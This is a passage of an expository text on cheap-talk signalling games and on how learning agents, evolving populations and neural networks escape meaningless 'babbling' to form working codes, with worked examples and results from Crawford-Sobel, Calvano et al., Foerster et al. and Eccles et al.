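Farrell's test rejects too many equilibria, even among fluent speakers. At b = 0.05, the highest action in the three-interval equilibrium is 0.733. Suppose the sender could announce "the state is above 0.756". A receiver that believed this would choose 0.878. A sender in state 0.756 would like 0.806, halfway between the two actions, so senders in higher states would gain from the announcement and senders in lower states would lose. The announcement is therefore credible, and the equilibrium fails the test. Chen and colleagues report that when the uniform example has several equilibria,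 none passes.

Farrell and Rabin argue that agents do not always communicate as much as their incentives allow. In their example, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and Rayco can hire her for one of the tasks or as a manager who chooses between them. Sally gets 3 as a manager, 2 if Rayco hires her for the right task and 1 if for the wrong one. Rayco gets 3, 5 and −2 in the same cases. If Sally keeps quiet, Rayco does best to make her a manager, and this is the sensible outcome. There is also an equilibrium in which she reveals the right task and earns only 2, but it holds only if Rayco takes "I won't tell you" as the name of one of the tasks.

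Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to messages about what the speaker plans to do. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to do what it said. "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests when the speaker and listener want to eat together. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other believes.

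The stag hunt passes only one of these tests. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Artemis says, "I plan to hunt stag." If Calliope believes this and hunts stag, Artemis does better by following through, getting 9 instead of 8. But Artemis would want Calliope to believe it even if she planned to hunt rabbits, because Calliope's choice of stag raises Artemis's payoff from 7 to 8. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that the statement therefore gives Calliope no information and that talk cannot help the two reach the better outcome. Farrell and Rabin see the force of this argument but suspect that in practice talk would help a good deal. They and Aumann disagree about whether people reason from the speaker's incentives alone, which the definition of equilibrium cannot settle.

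The two tests also apply to only one speaker at a time. If Pat announces "opera" while Chris announces "the fight", each statement may pass both tests, but the couple is no closer to coordinating.

Chen and colleagues propose a milder condition than Farrell's, called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium meets it if the sender in the lowest state likes its outcome at least as much as the outcome it would get if the receiver knew the state. At b = 0.05, the sender in state 0 wants the action 0.05. If the receiver knew the state, it would choose 0, which is 0.05 away. Babbling gives 0.5, which is 0.45 away, and the two-interval equilibrium gives 0.2, which is 0.15 away, so both fail. The three-interval equilibrium gives 0.067, which is 0.017 away, so it passes. In the uniform example, only the equilibrium with the most intervals ever meets the condition.

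The condition rests on the idea that a sender known to exaggerate upwards is believable when it admits to the lowest state. Chen and colleagues support this by adding a little honesty to the model. In one version, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver believes whatever it hears. In another, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. As these additions shrink to zero, the remaining equilibria satisfy the condition if the agents use monotone strategies, in which higher states go with higher messages. The result can fail if they don't. In a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, every equilibrium of the original game, including babbling, is the limit of equilibria in the game with possibly honest senders and credulous receivers.

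The proviso reintroduces a shared language. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* by Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) also assumes monotone strategies and shows, under a standard regularity condition, that agents who repeatedly adopt best responses to each other converge on a single equilibrium, the informative one. Of these arguments, this is the closest to a prediction about learning. But agents that must use higher messages for higher states already share part of a code, because both understand the order of the messages before they start. The messages in the two-state game, m1 and m2, have no such order.

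### Senders whose wishes do not depend on the state

The argument that free talk is useless when all senders want the same response assumed that no sender values two responses equally. When a sender does, free talk can carry information. Wolitzky gives an example from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing, which only the buyer knows. Without talk, the buyer expects either good to be worth 0.5 and buys half the time. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects that good to be worth 0.67 and buys two-thirds of the time. The seller has no reason to lie, since a sale of either good is worth the same.

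In a 2020 paper, the economists Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid worked out how well any such sender can do. Wolitzky illustrates their result with two equally likely states, 1 and 2, and three actions, 0, 1 and 2. The sender's payoff is the number of the action, whatever the state. The receiver gets 0 from action 0, 1/3 from an action that matches the state, and −1 from action 1 or 2 if it doesn't match. The receiver therefore takes action 1 or 2 only if it is at least 75% sure that the action matches the state. With no information, it picks action 0 and both agents get 0.

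The same game has an informative equilibrium. In state 2 the sender always says "2". In state 1 it says "1" two-thirds of the time and "2" the rest. A receiver that hears "1" is certain of state 1 and takes action 1, which gives the sender 1. A receiver that hears "2" is 75% sure of state 2, so actions 2 and 0 have the same expected payoff for it, and it chooses each half the time. The sender then gets 2 or 0 with equal probability, which also averages 1. Since both messages give the sender the same average payoff, it has no reason to change how often it sends each. Overall, the sender averages 1 and the receiver averages one-ninth.

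Talk helps in this game even though every sender ranks the three actions identically. The argument against informative talk assumes that no two responses tie for the sender, but the receiver's coin toss creates a fourth response that ties with action 1. Lipnowski and Ravid show more generally that the sender can secure a payoff s by free talk if it can split the receiver's initial belief into several beliefs that average back to the original and are each worth at least s to the sender. In the example, "certainly state 1" is worth 1 and "75% state 2" can be worth up to 2, so the sender can secure 1.

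Such equilibria are fragile. The sender has to randomize its messages with probabilities that depend on the state, even though the state does not matter to it. Wolitzky objects that if the sender had even the slightest private preference among the actions, its messages would probably depend on that preference rather than on the state. It is unclear whether the informative equilibria would survive.

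They are also inefficient. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, call an outcome efficient if no other possible outcome, even one the agents would have an incentive to abandon, gives one agent more without giving another less. In the example, if the sender always told the truth and the receiver always believed it, the sender would average 1.5 and the receiver a third. Both would do better than in the equilibrium, but the sender would then have an incentive to say "2" in state 1. Arieli and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that when the sender's wishes do not depend on the state, an outcome of free talk is efficient only if the receiver is certain to take the sender's favourite action, so the outcome is inefficient whenever talk changes what the receiver does.

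For cheap talk in general, they show that for all but a negligible set of payoff tables, an outcome can be efficient only if it involves no randomness. An agent randomises only between options it values equally, and the outcome can be efficient only if the other agent happens to value them equally too. An outcome without randomness can still be inefficient. The three-interval equilibrium at b = 0.05 involves no randomness, but a perfect code would be better for both agents.

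### Second senders and repeated play

These limits apply when one sender speaks once. Wolitzky describes how a second informed sender can remove them. The receiver asks both for the state. If the reports agree, it acts on them, and if they differ, it takes an action that both senders dislike at least as much as any other it might reasonably take. Neither sender gains by lying when the other is honest, so both tell the truth. Wolitzky adds that such an action may not exist, but that a similar scheme works when the range of states and actions is large compared with the senders' biases.

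Repetition can also help, even if the sender never finds out what the receiver did. *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies a sender and a receiver who play many rounds while the state changes at random. The receiver cannot check any single message, but it can count how often each one is sent. Suppose the game with actions 0, 1 and 2 is played in long blocks, and the receiver expects "2" in two-thirds of the rounds and "1" in one-third. Once the sender has used up its quota of "2"s, the receiver treats any further "2" as a "1". Because the sender can no longer say "2" all the time, the receiver doesn't need to protect itself with a coin toss and can take action 2 whenever it hears "2" within the quota. The sender's average rises from 1 to 1.67, as much as it could get by committing in advance to a rule for choosing messages. The receiver still averages one-ninth, so the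 sender gets the whole gain in this case.

Jain contrasts this with a 2022 result of Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, who found that repetition does not help a sender whose preferences do not depend on the state. They required each agent to play an exact best response after every possible history. Jain allows very small departures from the best response, and the quotas rely on that allowance because the receiver sometimes has to act on a message other than the one it heard towards the end of a block. Whether repetition helps therefore depends on whether the receiver will follow a rule that occasionally lowers its payoff slightly. Babbling also remains an equilibrium under repetition, since the two agents can play any single-round equilibrium in every round.

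## Whether learning moves agents away from meaningless messages

Babbling is an equilibrium even between agents with identical interests, but it may be unstable. Agents that start with meaningless messages and adapt in small steps will leave babbling if small deviations from it grow, and return to it if those deviations shrink. Either can happen in the two-state game, depending on how often each state occurs and how the agents learn.

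### The slope at babbling

Four probabilities describe everything the agents do in the two-state game. Let p be the chance that the sender sends m1 in state A, and q the chance that it sends m1 in state B. Let r be the chance that the receiver picks act A after m1, and s the chance that it picks act A after m2. When the states are equally likely, the average payoff is

½ × [ pr + (1 − p)s ] + ½ × [ q(1 − r) + (1 − q)(1 − s) ] = ½ + ½(p − q)(r − s)

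The first bracket is the chance of the right act in state A, and the second is the chance in state B. The difference p − q measures how strongly the sender signals, and r − s measures how strongly the receiver responds. Both differences are 0 under babbling, 1 under one protocol, and −1 under the opposite protocol.

Suppose each agent learns by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing its own probabilities a little in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. The payoff rises with p at the rate ½(r − s) and falls with q at the same rate. If the receiver ignores the messages, r = s, so both rates are 0 and the sender does not change. The receiver's rates depend on p − q in the same way, so the receiver does not change either if the sender's messages are meaningless. In *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues obtained the same product,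 (p − q)(r − s), for a game that pays +1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one. They point out that close to babbling the rates are too small for the agents to tune their probabilities reliably.

The outcome changes if both agents deviate slightly. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.1 × (r − s) to p − q, and 0.1 × (p − q) to r − s. The sum of the two differences therefore grows by 10% per step, and the gap between them shrinks by 10%. The table starts from p = 0.51, q = 0.49 and a receiver that ignores the messages.

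| Step | Sender's p − q | Receiver's r − s | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.500 |
| 24 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.505 |
| 36 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.548 |
| 48 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.971 |

Babbling is a saddle point here, a flat spot from which the payoff rises in some directions and falls in others. The agents return to it only if their initial deviations cancel exactly, as with p − q = 0.02 and r − s = −0.02. From any other start, they learn one of the two protocols. But the payoff hardly changes during the first half of learning, so an engineer who stopped training at step 24 would conclude that the agents were stuck.

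Agents escape meaningless messages more easily if one agent's behavior stays fixed. If the receiver is permanently slightly more likely to choose act A after m1 than after m2, the sender has a constant reward gradient to follow. Lőrincz and colleagues describe such a steady partner as a teacher, and say the difficulty arises when both agents learn at about the same speed.

### When one state is much more common

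Now suppose state A comes up 90% of the time. A receiver that hears m2 should pick act B only if state B is then more likely than state A. This requires 0.1 × (1 − q) to exceed 0.9 × (1 − p), so m2 has to be more than nine times as likely in state B as in state A.

Suppose the sender sends m2 in 80% of the rounds in state B and in 10% of those in state A. The message m2 is then eight times as likely in state B as in state A, but state A is nine times as common. A receiver that followed the messages would be right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 89% of rounds, while one that always picked act A would be right in 90%. Ignoring this sender is therefore the best reply, even though the signal is strong by most standards.

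When the two states are equally likely, any difference in how often the sender uses a message in each state changes the receiver's best act, so small deviations from babbling grow. They do not grow when one state has a 90% probability, because learning pushes a receiver near babbling strongly towards always picking act A, the best act in the common state. Once the receiver does this, messages don't affect its choice, so learning doesn't push the sender's probabilities in any direction. Chance can still move them, but the receiver does not react unless a message becomes more than nine times as likely in the rare state as in the common one.

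A state's frequency matters only in combination with the reward for a correct act in that state. In *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008) give each state a weight that depends on both. If the reward were 9 in the rare state and 1 in the common one, the weights would be equal, and babbling would be a saddle point again. An engineer can therefore make babbling unstable by raising the reward for the rare state.

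### When training rewards random behaviour

Reinforcement learning often includes an entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting unpredictably that keeps agents exploring. The entropy of a choice in nats is −Σ P × ln P, summed over the probabilities P of the options. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693, and a certain choice has an entropy of 0. Suppose each agent receives β times the average entropy of its own choices on top of its payoff.

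Near babbling, a sender that moves p and q apart by d loses about ½βd² of its bonus, and a receiver that moves r and s apart by d loses the same. Together they gain ½d² from better matching, which exceeds their combined loss of βd² only if β is below ½. When β is above ½, every small deviation loses more than it gains, and the saddle point becomes a local optimum.

A bonus below the threshold still slows the agents' move away from meaningless messages and makes the code they reach less reliable. In this game, best replies with a bonus satisfy p − q = tanh[(r − s)/2β], where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and the same equation holds with the agents swapped. The table gives the solutions.

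| Bonus weight β | Growth of a joint deviation, relative to no bonus | Chance that the sender picks the right message | Average payoff, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 97.9% | 0.958 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 85.5% | 0.752 |
| 0.5 or more | none | 50% | 0.500 |

In the two-state game, any bonus large enough to make babbling stable also makes a code impossible, but in larger games both can be stable. With K equally likely states and K messages, the same calculation shows that babbling is stable when the bonus β is above 1/K. With ten states and β = 0.15, babbling is stable and gives an expected reward of 0.1. A code in which each agent makes the right choice 98.8% of the time is also stable and gives about 0.975, but agents that start from random messages will not reach it by small steps.

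The thresholds assume that a match earns a reward of 1, and they shrink in proportion if the reward is smaller. If the engineer lowers β below the threshold during training, babbling becomes unstable.

### Populations that evolve

Biologists and economists also study whether populations move away from meaningless messages. In their models, each member follows a rule for sending and a rule for receiving, and rules with above-average payoffs become more common. In 1993 the economist Karl Wärneryd showed that, among agents with identical preferences, only full codes, which have a distinct message for each situation, pass a weak test of evolutionary stability.

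Suppose that, in the two-state game with equally likely states, everybody always sends m1 and picks act A. A few mutants then appear that send m1 when A is the right act and m2 when B is, and that pick A after m1 and B after m2. When a mutant meets an ordinary member, in either role, the act is right half the time, just as it is between two ordinary members. When two mutants meet, the act is always right and they earn 1 instead of 0.5, so the mutants spread.

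Jäger (2008) notes that Wärneryd considered only fixed rules, and random messages change the result. Let state A come up 90% of the time again. If everybody always sends m1, mutants earn the same 0.9 as everybody else in mixed encounters and spread as before. But if everybody sends messages by coin toss, a mutant that receives m2 picks act B and is wrong 90% of the time. Its average falls to 0.5 as a receiver and to 0.7 over both roles. Random messages therefore protect meaningless messages from mutants, because they leave no unused message that could take on a new meaning.

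With three or more states, a population can get stuck with a code that is only partly informative. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, and Christina Pawlowitsch, in a 2008 paper, independently studied the replicator dynamics, a model in which a rule's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its advantage over the average. They found that one-to-one codes are the only ones to which a population returns after every small disturbance. Yet many starting points lead to other outcomes, as in Hofbauer and Huttegger's example with three equally likely states.

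| State | What the sender does | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| A | sends m1 or m2 | answers both with act A |
| B | sends m3 | answers m3 with act B or act C |
| C | sends m3 | answers m3 with act B or act C |

This is partial pooling, in which some states share a message while another state has more messages than it needs. The agents are always right in state A and right half the time on average in the other two, so their average success rate is two-thirds. They could do better by using m2 for state B. But a sender that tries this gets act A in reply, because m2 has so far come only from state A, and a receiver that answers m2 with act B is wrong for the same reason. The agents can escape only if senders in state A happen to stop using m2, because receivers can then change their response to it without losing accuracy.

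Similar traps get worse as the game grows. With n states, the payoff in Hofbauer and Huttegger's version is 2/n. For ten states that is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for babbling and 1 for a code that identifies every state.

Pawlowitsch (2005), in *How much ambiguity can persist?*, worked out exactly which ambiguous codes can last, meaning that no mutant does better than the population it enters. A state may have several messages if no other state uses them, and several states may share a message if none of them uses any other. The three-state trap satisfies both conditions. Her result explains why populations in Martin Nowak and David Krakauer's 1999 simulations settled on codes with shared messages even though there were enough messages for each state to have its own.

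Mutation can free a population from some of these traps. Hofbauer and Huttegger added mutation to the two-state game, with separate rates for senders and receivers. If the states are equally likely, the population reaches a nearly full code from almost every starting point, with or without mutation. If one state is more likely, a population without mutation can get stuck with receivers always choosing the act for that state. With low mutation rates, it escapes only if receivers mutate fast enough compared with senders.

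| Chance of the common state | Receiver's mutation rate needed, as a multiple of the sender's |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 1.06 |
| 90% | 1.56 |
| 99% | 1.96 |

When senders and receivers mutate at the same rate, the trap holds once the common state comes up more than about 79% of the time. Mutation among senders keeps their rules evenly mixed, so messages stay uninformative, while mutation among receivers keeps a minority responding to messages, which rewards senders for using them. Hofbauer and Huttegger give the example of a receiving species with much longer generations than the sending species as an unfavourable case. They proved that the trap disappears when receivers mutate fast enough relative to senders, but their claim that almost every population then reaches a code rests on simulations for the full game.

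### Learning only from successes

A single pair of agents can also learn with almost no intelligence. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analysed a sender and a receiver that draw balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, which starts with one ball marked m1 and one marked m2. The receiver has one urn for each message, which starts with one ball for act A and one for act B. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the message marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that message and performs the act marked on it. Both put their balls back. If the act matches the state, each adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. If not, nothing changes.

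If the first success comes in state A, with m1 and act A, the sender's chance of sending m1 in state A rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as does the receiver's chance of answering m1 with act A. Then p − q and r − s are both 1/6, and the expected payoff is 0.514. A success always changes both agents in matching directions, so it produces the joint deviation required for gradient ascent to leave babbling. From this start, p − q and r − s always have the same sign, and the expected payoff never falls below one half.

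Argiento and colleagues proved that, when the states are equally likely, the share of successful rounds approaches 100% with probability 1. The agents are equally likely to settle on either of the two protocols. This is a strong guarantee for such a simple learner, but it applies only in the long run and to games with two states, two messages and two acts.

In simulations by Argiento and colleagues, the guarantee failed when the states were not equally likely. Some pairs ended with a receiver that ignored the signal and always chose the act for the common state. With three states, some pairs reached a full code and others approached partial pooling. But learning was so slow that the researchers were unsure whether partial pooling was an end point or a long delay.

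Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that for any number of equally likely states and messages, the expected payoff rises on average, so learning always converges. They also proved that it has a positive probability of converging to any code that satisfies Pawlowitsch's two conditions and uses every message. The success rate of such a code is the number of separate groups it forms divided by the number of states. The three-state trap has two groups, {A} and {B, C}, so pairs caught in it succeed two-thirds of the time forever. The theorem does not give the probability of getting trapped.

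| Setting | Where learning or evolution leads |
|---|---|
| Two equally likely states, urn learning | A full code, with certainty |
| Two equally likely states, replicator dynamics | A full code, from almost every start |
| Two states, one more common | A full code from some starts, a receiver that ignores messages from others |
| Three or more equally likely states | A full code from some starts, partial pooling from others |

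### A learning sender and an attentive receiver

Artificial agents usually learn faster than urn models and often have many states to report. *The Algorithmic Advantage*, by Emilio Calvano, Clemens Possnig and Juha Tolvanen, studies a learning sender in a version of the Crawford-Sobel game with K messages and K equally likely states, evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

The sender uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every combination of state and message. After each round, it moves the estimate for the combination it just used slightly towards the payoff it received. It favours messages with high estimates, and a temperature setting controls how strongly. At a high temperature its choices are almost random, and as the temperature falls it concentrates on the messages with the highest estimates. It also sends a completely random message with a small fixed probability.

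The receiver does not learn in the main model. In every round it knows the sender's current probabilities, works out the average state given the message, and chooses that number.

Learning moves agents away from babbling in this model. Suppose there are 21 states, 0.05 apart, and the sender uses every message equally often in every state, so the receiver always chooses 0.5. If the sender then becomes twice as likely to send message 7 in state 0.9, the average state given message 7 rises to 0.518, and the receiver chooses that number. In state 0.9 this is closer to the truth than 0.5, so the sender's estimate for message 7 rises and it sends the message more often. In state 0.1, 0.518 is further from the truth, so the sender sends message 7 less often there. Both changes raise the average state given message 7 further, so the message comes to indicate a high state.

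Temperature has the same effect as an entropy bonus. Calvano and colleagues show that the sender's resting points are equilibria of a game with an added temperature-dependent term that favours randomness. When the stability calculation is extended to their game, the threshold temperature is twice the variance of the state, or about 0.18 for 21 states. Babbling is stable only above that temperature. In the simulations the temperature ended at 0.0001, well below the threshold.

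Calvano and colleagues prove that when the agents share interests and the final temperature and exploration rate are low, the sender can settle only on codes with three properties.

- Each message covers an unbroken run of states.
- The middle state, 0.5, shares its messages with no other state. A message that no state favours reaches the receiver only through random exploration, so the receiver answers it with 0.5, which is exactly what the sender wants in the middle state.
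- Neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one. If they differed by more, the sender at the edge of the larger group would do at least as well by sending the smaller group's message.

These properties guarantee a minimum payoff. On a scale where babbling scores 0 and full revelation scores 1, the minimum is 0.980 for 21 states, and it approaches 1 as the number of states grows. The worst code with these properties gives 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 their own messages and groups the other states into larger and larger sets towards the ends, with 0.85 to 1 sharing one message.

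Calvano and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations starting from babbling and 1,000 starting from full revelation, each for up to 100 million rounds, and every run converged.

| Starting code | Lowest score | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Full revelation | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The scores are high partly because the scale penalizes small errors only lightly. A code that divided the 21 states into seven groups of three would score 0.982, although it would convey only 2.8 of the 4.4 bits needed to identify the state. The missing information hardly affects payoffs in this game, but it would matter to an agent that needed the exact state.

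### Why exploration prevents a perfect code

No run reached full revelation, and runs that began there moved away from it, because the receiver allows for random messages. If the sender reports truthfully but sends a random message a tenth of the time, a receiver that hears "0.9" chooses 0.86, because some of those messages come from other states. A receiver that hears "0.95" chooses 0.905. The sender therefore does better in state 0.9 by reporting 0.95, even though the two agents want the same thing. As the sender exaggerates in more states, the extreme messages cover wider groups of states, and the states near 0 and 1 end up pooled.

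With 21 states, this temptation arises only if the sender explores more than about 5% of the time, and the fixed exploration rate in the simulations was 0.1%. But the sender starts at a high temperature, so it explores heavily at first and learns a pooled code, which is still an equilibrium after exploration has died down. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the temperature very slowly, the sender nearly always found full revelation.

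### When the sender wants a higher action

The second half of the study gives the sender a bias b towards higher actions. Calvano and colleagues prove that if b is more than half the distance between adjacent states (0.025 with 21 states), learning cannot settle on any equilibrium, including babbling and the interval equilibria of Crawford and Sobel. The sender's behaviour therefore never settles, because it could do so only near an equilibrium.

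In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, play cycled. Senders in the highest states permanently shared one or more messages. Below a cutoff, the sender in each state learned to send the message of a higher state to pull the receiver's action upwards. The lowest state's old message then appeared only through random exploration, so the receiver began to respond to it with an action close to 0.5. Senders in states near the middle preferred this response and switched to that message, which separated them from the lower states that had been imitating them until the imitation began again.

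The messages kept changing their meaning, but at any given moment they carried a good deal of information about the state. Both agents earned more on average than in the best equilibrium of the static game. This is consistent with Crawford and Sobel, whose limit applies to a sender that has no profitable exaggeration left. The Q-learning sender always has one left, because the receiver reinterprets the messages after every change and the sender must then learn the new interpretation by trial and error.

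Slow cooling helped when the sender and the receivers shared interests, but it lowered the sender's payoff when they did not. A designer who doesn't know which case applies therefore cannot choose a cooling speed that suits both.

### What the escape from babbling depends on

Two assumptions do most of the work in Calvano and colleagues' result, and it is possible to remove them one at a time.

The receiver notices every change in the sender's behaviour at once. When messages are nearly meaningless, an ordinary learner would need many rounds to notice that message 7 had become slightly more common in state 0.9, and by then the sender might have drifted back. Calvano and colleagues extend their proof to a receiver that learns, but only in the limit where it learns infinitely faster than the sender. They conjecture that a receiver slower than the sender would make outcomes less informative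 and might let the cycles collapse into babbling. Their receiver also understands any assignment of messages to states, which they admit is a strong assumption. When they assumed instead that some receivers take messages literally, the patterns were similar and the sender settled on the literal vocabulary.

The receiver also responds to even slight information, because it can choose any number and its best choice is the average state given the message. When that average moves from 0.5 to 0.518, so does the action, which changes the sender's payoff. If the receiver could choose only 0, 0.5 or 1, it would pick 0.5 until the average rose above 0.75 or fell below 0.25. Doubling the use of message 7 in state 0.9 would then leave the sender's payoff unchanged, so babbling would survive small deviations.

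An attentive receiver is therefore not enough by itself, nor would it be in the two-state game where state A has a 90% probability.

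## Why trained agents often fail to find a working code

The sender in *The Algorithmic Advantage* could stop babbling because its receiver immediately worked out the best response to every small change. When two neural networks both learn by trial and error, neither starts with such a partner. At first, the sender's messages are close to random and the receiver's actions hardly depend on them. Training often ends without a working code, even when both agents earn exactly the same reward.

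The sender gains nothing from sending meaningful messages until the receiver listens, and the receiver gains nothing from listening until the messages are meaningful. Researchers call this the joint exploration problem. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a sender that stumbles on a useful message earns nothing if the receiver does not yet interpret it correctly, and so becomes less likely to send it again.

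Suppose the receiver in the two-state game picks act A 51% of the time after m1 and 49% of the time after m2. In state A, the sender then earns a reward of 1 in 51% of rounds with m1 and 49% with m2. m1 is slightly better on average, but each reward is either 1 or 0 and depends almost entirely on the receiver's near-random choice. The sender would need to try each message about 5,000 times in state A before the difference in success rates reached twice its standard error. By then, the receiver's own learning would probably have changed how it responds to the messages.

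The number of policies to search also grows quickly as the task gets larger. Foerster and colleagues trained agents on a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, in random order, and can leave a light switch on or off for the next visitor. They go free if one of them correctly announces that everybody has visited. With four prisoners and ten days, each agent has 4^88,572 possible policies, and which of them are useful depends on what the other agents do with the switch.

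### Messages as actions, or gradients through the channel

Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of training such agents. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), an agent treats its message as another action. It estimates how much reward each message will lead to, usually sends the one with the highest estimate, and corrects the estimate when the reward arrives. The 51% problem applies fully to RIAL.

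Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) uses the receiver's errors to train the sender. During training, the message is a real number that goes straight from the sender's network into the receiver's. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in that number would have altered the receiver's prediction error, then passes this gradient back through the channel to adjust the sender.

The two-state game shows why this helps. Let the message be a number x between 0 and 1. Suppose that when x is high, the receiver's network predicts a reward slightly above 0.5 for act A and slightly below 0.5 for act B. This tiny sensitivity to x comes from the network's random starting weights and means nothing yet.

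| State | Receiver's act | Reward | Change in x that would have reduced the receiver's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | Up, because the prediction for act A was too low |
| A | B | 0 | Up, because the prediction for act B was too high |
| B | A | 0 | Down, because the prediction for act A was too high |
| B | B | 1 | Down, because the prediction for act B was too low |

The sender learns to raise x in state A and lower it in state B, and the receiver's random choice of act no longer hides which way x should change. If the starting weights had leaned the other way, all four entries would flip and the agents would learn the opposite protocol. With DIAL, the receiver's initial predictions must still happen to depend slightly on x, because otherwise the gradient is zero.

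In the riddle with three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both learned an optimal policy within 5,000 training episodes. With four, RIAL did no better than agents without a channel unless all the agents shared one network. The gap between RIAL and DIAL was wider in a game where two agents each see a handwritten digit and have to name the other's digit after exchanging one bit per step. RIAL failed to learn the game, while DIAL learned a binary code for the digits.

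DIAL requires a single training process with access to both agents' networks, so it can't train agents that learn separately, as people and animals do, or programs whose owners will not share their networks. The agents also have to exchange real numbers during training, even if they will later send only discrete symbols. Foerster and colleagues added noise to the channel in training, which pushed the numbers towards two extremes, making them easy to convert into bits. Eccles and colleagues object that passing gradients between agents effectively models them as a single agent.

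### Losses that reward signalling and listening

Eccles and colleagues kept the RIAL approach, with separate learners and discrete messages, and asked why it so often ends in babbling. They give two reasons why, when one agent makes weak use of the channel, the other may not learn from it. If one act is clearly best without communication, as in the two-state game where one state comes up 90% of the time, the receiver should ignore messages that are close to random. The entropy bonus also pushes the sender's messages back towards randomness.

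Their remedy adds a training term for each agent that does not depend on the other agent's progress. Machine-learning researchers call such a term an auxiliary loss, and training tries to make it as small as possible. The signalling loss is

L = −λ × H(average messages) + [ H(messages given the situation) − target ]²

where H is entropy and λ is a weight. A sender lowers the loss by using all its messages equally often overall while being fairly predictable in any particular situation. Eccles and colleagues usually set the target at half the maximum possible entropy. They first tried simply maximising the mutual information between message and situation, but this led to poor solutions. They suspect that the gradients became infinite as the sender approached certainty, and that the policies with little randomness form separate islands, so that a sender cannot move gradually from one to another.

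In the two-state game with λ = 1, the maximum entropy is 0.693 nats and the target is 0.347.

| Sender's rule | Entropy of messages overall | Entropy given the state | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always m1 | 0 | 0 | 0.120 |
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.573 |
| m1 in A and m2 in B, 89% of the time | 0.693 | 0.347 | −0.693 |
| m1 in A and m2 in B, always | 0.693 | 0 | −0.573 |

The loss is lower for a rough code than for babbling or pooling. It is also lower for a rough code than for a perfect one, so the task reward has to move the agents from the rough code to the perfect one. A sender that reports something irrelevant can also get as low a loss as one that reports something relevant.

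The listening loss rewards a receiver for differing from the version of its policy that predicts its acts without the messages:

L = −Σ | P(act, with messages) − P(act, messages blanked) |

where the sum runs over the possible acts. A receiver that ignores messages has a loss of 0. One that picks act A with probability 0.9 after m1 and 0.1 after m2 looks like a coin toss when the messages are blanked, so its loss is −(0.4 + 0.4) = −0.8. A receiver that follows either protocol perfectly reaches −1, even if the sender uses the opposite one. Eccles and colleagues say the losses are meant only to get the channel into use, after which ordinary learning can find a useful code.

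They tested this on a task in which each agent sees a different handwritten digit. The sender picks one of 20 messages, and the receiver names the sum of the two digits. Both agents earn 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Whatever digit the receiver sees, ten sums are possible and about equally likely, so a pair without communication can earn about 0.1 on average. No act is clearly best, so the 90% problem does not explain a failure in this task. The remaining explanations are the entropy bonus and the weak learning signal.

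Their other task, Treasure Hunt, is set in a grid with four vertical tunnels, one with treasure at the bottom. One agent can find the treasure quickly but never reach it. The other can reach it but sees only a small area around itself, so it has to search tunnel by tunnel. Each agent sends one of five symbols at every step. Eccles and colleagues ran each version 50 times and counted a run as successful if its reward passed 0.2 in the digit task or 13 in Treasure Hunt, which was the best result of 50 runs without a channel.

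| Loss added | Digit task: successful runs | Digit task: reward in those runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average reward, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 0.92 | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 0.99 | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 0.98 | 94% | 15.14 |

The digit task supports the idea that the channel was not the obstacle. The same networks with the same 20 messages went from no successful runs to 50 out of 50, with an almost perfect score.

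The codes in Treasure Hunt remained incomplete. In a typical run with both losses, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether that tunnel held the treasure, leaving its partner to search the others. When the finder sent one particular symbol, the treasure was in that tunnel 75% of the time. The partner acted on this message. When Eccles and colleagues overrode the channel with that symbol, the partner reached the tunnel after 36 steps on average instead of 101. The two agents had settled on a partly informative code, much like the partial pooling seen in evolving populations, and the losses did not push them to improve it.

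### Which agent learns first

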